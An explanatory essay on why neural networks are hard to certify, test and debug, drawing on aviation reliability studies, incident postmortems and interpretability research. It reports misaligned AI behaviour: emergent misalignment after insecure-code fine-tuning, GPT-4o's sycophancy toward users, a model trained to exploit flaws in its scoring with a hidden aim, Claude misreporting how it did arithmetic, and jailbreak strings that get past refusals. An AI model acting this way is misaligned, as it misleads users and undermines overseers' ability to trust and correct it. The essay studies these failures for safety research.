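One in a million is a modest standard in aviation, where the figure engineers quote most often for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). That standard is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure within 30 years, and each aircraft has several systems that could cause one.

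In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test a program against a requirement of this kind (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). They allowed the program a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
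|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Repairing the program during the test doesn't help enough either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

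They also give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is one half, and the chance that it will run for another million is about one in a thousand. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the record of the method that produced the program. But if a company has used a method successfully on ten projects, similar reasoning gives a chance of 11/12 that the eleventh will succeed, which is far too low to provide that confidence.

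These results have held up well. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate with statistical tests, a difficulty acknowledged in the IEC's safety standard for programmable systems. Regulators still allow airliners to fly because they also rely on simple designs, careful reviews and long experience with similar aircraft.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which favours neural networks. If people use a system only occasionally but can test it quickly, testing can establish even extreme reliability. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need about 16 months of testing. Developers can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, so they can easily generate three million answers. However, someone has to judge whether each answer is right. If a doctor needs two minutes to check a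 recommended dose, checking three million doses would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work.

### Independent trials and familiar cases

The rule of three makes two assumptions. One is that the trials are independent. If someone made the hospital's 3,000 test cases by rewording the details of 30 patients a hundred times each, the evidence is closer to 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

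The assumption that failures are independent also matters when people use one program to check another. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in a million runs. They run once a second and vote on each result, so two have to fail together to cause harm. The chance of that happening in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program had already shown that separate programmers make related mistakes. Neural networks that learn from much the same text probably make related mistakes too.

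The other assumption is that the test cases resemble those in use. Engineers call a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use distribution shift. Suppose a network that looks for fractures in X-rays misses half of the fractures in images from a new portable scanner but makes no other errors. Images from this scanner make up one in 10,000 of the fracture images in the hospital's tests. A test on 3,000 fracture images then has an 86% chance of showing no misses, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the miss rate. If the hospital then buys more of these scanners and their share of fracture images rises to 2%, the network will miss one fracture in 100. That is ten times the bound, even though the network hasn't changed and the calculation was correct.

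Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with ordinary software. They say nobody knows how to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody can measure how much more demanding the second environment is.

### What physics adds to a test

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that engineers make bridges, planes and rockets reliable partly by knowing the physical principles involved and designing each part accordingly. This lets them predict behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including untested ones. Developers of neural networks can't predict behaviour this way. They only search for weights that score well in training, so they have to experiment on the trained network to find out what it can do.

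He adds that how much the safety of older technologies owed to theory, and how much to trial and error, is an empirical question, and he expected case studies to be revealing. Critics of neural networks often leave out this caveat. Durand and Lesley's propeller tests are a good case study. They had no complete theory, but they had a rule for comparing propellers of the same shape, so they could work out which untested propellers a test result covered. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding when two requests to a chatbot are alike enough for a test of one to cover the other. A theory also helps only if people apply it to the right danger, as the makers of the Comet learned.

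Carlsmith is mainly concerned with future systems that make plans and understand their own situation. He thinks it may be impossible to keep the cases these systems encounter in use close to those in training, partly because the systems themselves change the world. Simpler programs already do something similar, as when a navigation program makes a quiet road busy by sending thousands of drivers down it.

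### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers fail by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a year later, a network identified a panda in a photograph with 58% confidence. After the researchers changed each pixel by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the network labelled the animal a gibbon with 99% confidence.

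Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the large number of inputs. Suppose a unit in a network adds up 150,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes each input by 0.007 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by less than 0.03. A tester who adds random noise to pictures will therefore conclude that the network is robust, even though someone who knows the weights can make it fail immediately.

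Researchers have reduced the problem but not solved it. On a standard collection of small pictures, the best classifier of 2024 correctly identified about 94% of ordinary pictures and 74% of pictures altered to fool it. Chatbots have a similar weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of apparently meaningless characters that made chatbots answer requests they normally refused. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though on some systems this now took its experts hours instead of minutes. Developers can therefore expect such attacks to exist without being able to list the inputs that will work.

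### Underspecification

Networks that score almost the same on one test can also behave very differently on other inputs. In 2019, Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained a language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only random choices such as the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

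In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification, because the training data and the test together don't specify which of many possible networks the developer will get. They also found it in medical networks. Copies that detected eye disease equally well in photographs from familiar cameras differed much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

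The remedy is to train many copies of a model and test them on unusual cases, but the largest models now cost so much to train that developers seldom train one twice. They therefore rarely learn how differently a second copy would have behaved.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a failure that requires neither an attacker, as adversarial examples do, nor unfamiliar cases, as underspecification does. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security weakness. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also began to give harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

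*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two comparisons they ran. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. So the insecure code was not enough by itself, and it mattered that the assistant in the examples gave it to someone who had asked for ordinary help.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a later replication, reports that the same kind of training made GPT-4o worse on all six tests used. Misaligned answers rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, and 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. The model still answered many questions as before, so a short conversation with it might reveal nothing unusual.

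The effect also varies unpredictably between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study that found no misaligned answers after insecure-code training of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four models tested, including two larger Qwen models. That study asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. The two results may not conflict, since the models differ in size and an average score can fall without any answer counting as misaligned. Chance also affects whether the effect appears. The replication trained each model twice with different random choices, and it uses a separate label for models that show the effect only once.

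*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, made the model broadly misaligned, as insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because subtle errors are the most likely to enter training data unnoticed.

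Explanations came after the discovery, and they differ. The same researchers found patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned personas, and argued that narrow training on bad answers strengthens them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that some models' good behaviour depends heavily on a single direction in their internal activity, so disturbing it has wide effects. This would explain why the models that behaved best at first worsened the most.

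Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning a model on code can damage its medical advice or moral judgement, so in principle the developer has to repeat every test, not just the coding tests they would naturally rerun. Failure-free trials from before the fine-tuning also no longer count towards the rule of three, because they were run on a different set of weights.

### Ordinary software has gaps too

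Defenders of neural networks can reply that people have long used software with the same defect. The software engineer David Parnas described it in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), after he resigned from a panel on computing for America's planned missile defence. He contrasts software with the continuous systems that traditional engineers mostly work with, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15, so engineers can infer what happens between the loads they test.

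Programmers can't assume that a program that works in two cases will also work in the cases between them. A calendar program may handle 2023 and 2025 correctly but crash on 29 February 2024. Parnas thought this would remain true however much the technology improved. He described programming as a craft of trial and error, in which companies release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, and users then learn to avoid the remaining bugs.

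This is a good reply to the claim that gaps between tests make safe use impossible. But programmers can fill some of these gaps by reading the code. They can see that the calendar program treats leap years separately, for example, and add a test for them. Nobody can read a large neural network's weights in that way.

Parnas argued that nobody could trust the missile-defence software, because it had to work the first time and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. He trusted some of the AI programs of his day even less than ordinary code. Their developers added a new rule of thumb whenever they found a case that the old ones didn't cover, and he complained that "one never knows when the program will fail".

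Parnas's argument doesn't favour neural networks, even though most of them are continuous functions of their numerical inputs. As the panda example shows, engineers also need to know how steeply the output can change, and for large networks the guarantees that mathematicians can prove are too weak to help much. Small changes to text can also change its meaning abruptly, as when adding the word "not" reverses an instruction.

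### Smooth averages

Some aspects of neural networks are predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. By their measure, each tenfold increase in computing power lowered the error by about 11%. OpenAI later reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's average error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

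Engineers can rarely predict the results of a large project this accurately. But an average over millions of words contains very little information about rare events. If a model gives a lethal instruction once in a million answers, correcting that fault will hardly change its average error.

### Forecasts from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures in a large set of requests from a small set in which none occurred. They wanted to do this because a company may test a model on 1,000 requests and then receive billions a day. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

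A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request differently each time. Jones and colleagues measure the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour, and call this the request's elicitation probability. Suppose a model refuses a request for a poison recipe 99 times in 100. An ordinary test that asks once will probably record a pass, but the request is a near miss, and the rule of three doesn't take that into account.

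The next step is to see how quickly the near misses get worse as the number of requests grows. If p is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues define a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that for large n the scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The method estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Along this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves each time.

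| Requests at least this dangerous | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

If someone tried the worst request in a test of 1,000 just once, the model would probably pass. But a company preparing for 100,000 such requests should expect one of them to work about a third of the times it is tried.

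Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for sets of 10,000 or more, then compared their forecasts with the real results and with forecasts from a simpler statistical model. They mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

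| Forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| highest elicitation probability | a factor of 50 | a factor of 250 |
| share of requests above a danger threshold | a factor of 6 to 7 | a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test requests | a factor of 20 | a factor of 300 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was much larger than that, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were dangerously low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler model. They are accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is probably coming, but not to certify that there won't be one.

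In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, and varied the standing instructions that told the model what kind of assistant to be. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad action were off by only 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 for questions where none of the instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad action, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it is free to act.

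Over many requests, a neural network can be very likely to produce a harmful answer even though no single request looks risky. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99%.

The method still depends on the test requests resembling those in use, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Attackers adapt to a model, and ordinary users find new things to do with it. The forecasts also covered sets of requests at most a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to much larger numbers of requests, but Butler and Finelli had warned against such extrapolation, because a statistical model that works at moderate failure rates may not work at extremely low ones.

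### Predicting where emergent misalignment will appear

Research in 2026 has begun to make emergent misalignment more predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the models' activity in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions, which may help explain why the misalignment spreads.

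If this works for other models, a developer could find out before paying for fine-tuning which questions to test again. But a developer would look for such a pattern only after learning that narrow training can cause broad misalignment.

### Rates and kinds

Someone has to name a failure before any of these methods can forecast it. Jones and colleagues can estimate how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas because they have a test that detects such explanations. When people know what to look for, can check answers easily, and keep both the network and its use the same, they can forecast a failure rate about as well as for any other product. A network with fixed weights that reads X-rays in one hospital comes close to meeting these conditions. Its failures are no harder to predict than those of ordinary software, and it is much easier to test than an aircraft.

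New kinds of failure, however, are harder to predict in large neural networks than in older technologies. Older industries have missed them too, but their engineers usually had fewer possibilities to check. Metal can tear, buckle, rust or crack from fatigue, and changing a plane's window frames doesn't change how its engines run. A general-purpose chatbot can produce anything that people can write down, and training it on one subject can change how it behaves on all the others.

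People can still estimate how often they will be surprised. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for doing this, which he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a developer collects 200 reports of failures, sorts them by kind, and finds 30 kinds that occur exactly once. The chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has reported is about 30/200, or 15%. The managers whom Parnas described used a rough version of this method when they waited for new errors to become rare.

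The estimate doesn't show what the new failure will be or how much harm it will do. It also holds only if the system and its users stay the same, so a company that replaces its model every few months has to start counting again with each new model.

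## Are the failures of neural networks harder to trace and repair?

A developer who can forecast how often a network will fail still has to decide what to do after a failure. Programmers usually look for the cause and remove it, and the history of debugging suggests that five conditions let them succeed. Neural networks meet each condition only in part.

| Condition | What developers can do with a neural network | What they lack |
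|---|---|---|
| They can reproduce the fault. | run the same weights on the same input again | identical results on a busy service, and often the user's conversation |
| They can localise the cause. | record every number inside the network | a reliable account of what most of the numbers do together |
| Someone has written down the intended behaviour. | publish principles and write tests | a rule that settles whether most answers are right |
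| They can isolate parts. | switch off any unit and leave the rest alone | units that each do a separate job |
| They can check a repair for side effects. | rerun thousands of tests quickly | a way to know which behaviour a change could affect |

### Better access than any market allows

Some entries in the middle column are better than anything investigators of the older systems had. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argues that neural networks are the most readable design for a general intelligence that anyone knows how to build. Brains also consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, but brain cells fire at different times, and the strength of even one connection is hard to measure. A network's weights are stored in a digital file, and its calculations happen in a fixed order. Anthropic's researchers note in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023)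 that they can record the activity of every neuron (one of the network's units) at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

Investigators of the Flash Crash could not rerun the afternoon without the large sale to see whether prices still collapsed. But researchers can run thousands of such comparisons in a day on a neural network. *Neuron Persona Library* tested a model with 442,368 neurons by raising and then lowering each one's activation while leaving the others alone, and asking the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

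1a3orn also thinks networks are hard to read because of their subject matter, not because they are made of matrices (blocks of weights). Any system that predicts human writing well has to represent much of what people write about, so it would be hard to understand whatever it was made of. A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* objected that if researchers can translate a network into a more abstract description, someone could in principle have built the system from such a description. That may be true, but nobody has done it, so people who want a chatbot today can't choose that design. 1a3orn admits that the lack of an easier alternative doesn't make the matrices easier to interpret.

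Dean Ball, who doubted in 2024 that anyone would ever explain neural networks perfectly, similarly argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that researchers start with perfect information about the inside of a network, whereas natural scientists often struggle to get any. He adds that developers still steer their models by poking and prodding them, without really knowing why this works.

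### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model can give different answers to the same request even when developers switch off the randomness in its choice of words, so that it always takes the most probable one. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tried this on a large model from Alibaba. They asked it 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers.

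The differences came from rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Busy servers process several people's requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests there are. A tiny difference may decide between two almost equally probable words, and the rest of the answer follows from the word chosen. He and his colleagues rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly.

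Developers can therefore make a network's answers reproducible if they accept some drawbacks, much as Mozilla's programmers did with rr. An agent's failures are harder to reproduce because agents also read websites and files that may have changed since the failure, so developers have to record those too.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fullest account of what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found the company's first statement rather thin, but he likened this one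 to a good report on a service outage, though the fault here was in the model's personality.

The fault probably arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, other programs score them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The score combines several signals, and the update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

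Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal but only 0.3 from users, who don't like criticism. A flattering answer gets 0.4 from the main signal and 0.9 from users. With these invented numbers, changing the balance between the two signals can change which answer scores higher.

| Weight of the main signal | Weight of user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
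|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 |

OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its changes to how it used feedback, memory and newer data had each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It noticed the problem over the first weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began to restore the earlier version on Monday, which took about another day.

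OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the release process had no test for it, and such a test is hard to write because whether praise is flattery depends on how good the work is. A test for a calendar program, by contrast, can simply check that 29 February exists in 2024. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat it as a reason to block a release.

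Going back to the old version proved that something in the update had caused the fault, but not which part. To find that part by experiment, as delta debugging does, OpenAI would have had to train versions that left out one or more of the changes. Three changes can be combined in eight ways and ten in 1,024, and training each version takes far more computation than replaying a few clicks in a browser. OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, covers what went into the training but not which weights produced the flattery.

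Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses this episode to argue that developers need an equivalent of the stack trace. When a model misbehaves, no error message points to the problem, and developers retrain the model on different data. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells interpretability research, but OpenAI's account supports the description. Goodfire suggests that with better tools, the testers' vague unease might have led someone to the cause before the release.

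### Three bugs around a model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software that runs the models; the networks themselves had not changed.

| Bug | Began | What went wrong | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long conversations. | 4 September |
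| Corrupted output | 25 August | Very unlikely words became probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers. | 2 September |
| Word selection | late August | The software sometimes left out the most probable next word. | 4 September |

The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they divided requests among servers, and two days later the figure reached 16% in the worst hour. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests in that conversation were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had constant problems while others had none, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

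The third bug was the hardest to find. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so different steps could rank different words as most probable. In late August they corrected this and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. For certain numbers of simultaneous requests, the shortcut could return completely wrong results.

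This fault came and went depending on what the computer did just before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually reduced it to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's AI chips and correct ones on an ordinary processor. They sent the code to the faulty software's maintainers and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

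They could get this far because the shortcut was supposed to return the most probable words, and anyone could check whether it did by doing the full calculation. Nobody at OpenAI could check a single neuron in GPT-4o this way, because no one had decided what that neuron should do.

However, the bugs engineers could explain lasted longer than the one they could only partly explain. The routing error went uncorrected for 30 days, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within about five days. Part of the delay came from the network itself. Anthropic found that its tests had missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which made ordinary faults in the surrounding software harder to see. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

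Restoring an old version is quick because nobody has to explain the fault first. But it works only if the old version didn't have the fault and people can manage without the new version's other changes. The strings of characters that Andy Zou and colleagues found in 2023 exploited a weakness that earlier chatbots shared, so developers had no safe version to restore.

### Changing anything changes everything

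Developers who can't go back to an earlier version have to change the network, and a change in one place can affect many others. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), David Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Even in a very small model, a change to one input can alter how the model uses another. Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two equally good thermometers, and training gives each a weight of one half. If the first thermometer breaks and produces random readings, and someone trains the model again, the first thermometer's weight falls to zero and the second's rises to one, even though the second thermometer has not changed. Sculley and colleagues wrote that changes to the choice of training examples or the settings of the training process have the same kind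 of effect. They recommended keeping models separate where possible and watching for changes in their predictions.

Research on editing has found such effects in language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a single fact in a model's weights, so that it wrote as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. 1a3orn counts this among the successes of interpretability. But a model that places the tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and far from the Louvre. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several editing methods on thousands of such consequences and found that the edited models often failed to infer them. The next year, Akshat Gupta and colleagues repeatedly edited the same model. It gradually lost earlier edits and the ability to do other tasks, then suddenly became almost useless.

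Peter Hase and colleagues used a standard method to find the layer where a model seemed to store a fact, then edited different layers. They found that the method's results did not help predict which layer was best to edit. Programmers expect that finding the faulty line will tell them where to make the repair, but that was not true here. These experiments used models much smaller than those of 2026, so the exact results may not carry over.

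Retraining also has side effects. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code also damages its answers about other subjects. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training even on harmless, widely used data made chatbots somewhat more willing to help with dangerous requests.

The role of one part of a network is also hard to isolate by switching that part off. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind disabled whole layers of a language model and found that later layers often made up for much of the loss. A researcher who switches off one part and sees little change in the answer may therefore wrongly conclude that the part played no role in producing it.

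Taken literally, the principle that "changing anything changes everything" (CACE) is an exaggeration. A chatbot retrained to write better poems can usually still add numbers. Repairs to ordinary software often cause new faults too, but a programmer who changes a function can list the other functions that use it and test those first. A developer who changes a network's weights has no such list, so the only protection is to test as widely as possible.

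### Following one answer through a network

Interpretability researchers are trying to supply what Goodfire asks for, a trace of what happened inside. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that draws an attribution graph, a map of how a model got from one request to one answer. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the first. They build it from features, patterns of activity that are rarely active and often have a meaning that people can recognise, such as "rhymes with *it*".
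2. They run one request and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They remove the weak links, which leaves a graph that people can read, a little like the spans in a Dapper trace.
4. They return to the original network, suppress or strengthen a feature, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The fourth step is important because the graph describes an imitation. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic says this work is more like finding out how a mouse works than analysing a program. Researchers see which parts become active, turn one off, and check whether the behaviour stops.

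In one of Anthropic's examples, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the break between the two lines. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that they had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of its line. When they suppressed these features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. These experiments are strong evidence that the early activity helped determine the whole line.

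The method can also show that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is wrong. When Claude was asked to add 36 and 59, it answered correctly, and its explanation described the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers found that it had instead used two processes, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit.

But Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and the examples they published come mostly from that quarter. Even for a request of a few dozen words, someone needed several hours to make sense of a graph, whereas a programmer gets a stack trace within a second of almost any crash. The imitation also misses some of what the original network does, and the method doesn't explain why the model pays attention to some words more than others, so a fault in either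 place would not appear in the graph.

Another Anthropic experiment that year came closer to debugging. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result suggests that access to a model's weights helps, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the successful ones could also search the training data for clues.

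### The case against feature maps

Many researchers had hoped to go further and map all of a model's features. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how this hope faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams' maps of the same model didn't agree. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on unrelated text.

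Simpler methods also did better than sparse autoencoders at practical tasks. In 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind compared ways of detecting harmful requests, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a basic statistical method, and gave them lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that they also did worse than simple alternatives on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts in models and steering their answers. Researchers have also obtained plausible features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so plausible features are weak evidence that people have found what a network learned.

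*Methodological disaster zone* nevertheless defends the field by comparing it with post-training, the work of turning a raw model into a useful assistant. When post-training went badly, researchers carried on and made progress without declaring a crisis. This is a fair reason to continue research in the field, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to trace a fault now.

### Are networks easier to read than people thought?

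In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and earlier studied neurons at OpenAI, argued that researchers had been using the maps to solve the wrong problem. Most researchers believed in superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. If the theory is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study anything, and sparse autoencoders were meant to do that. Cammarata says that he and others misread the evidence for superposition.

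The most famous piece of that evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape they share. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it.

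He thinks that other neurons which seem to respond to several unrelated things usually began by responding to one thing and then expanded to related ones. For example, he describes a neuron in a language model that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to a mix of words beginning with "pr", strings of code and some Bengali, but when he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

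In 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Based on a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

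The sample of 500 is large enough that chance would rarely move the estimate by more than about four percentage points. A bigger problem is who decides what counts as one meaning. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, though he considers the work an important advance. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. An inventive person can find a common theme in almost any group of pictures. A better test would be to write down a neuron's meaning, then have someone else use it to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs, including ones chosen to prove the description wrong. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper.

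Other critics doubt the result would matter much even if it were true. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

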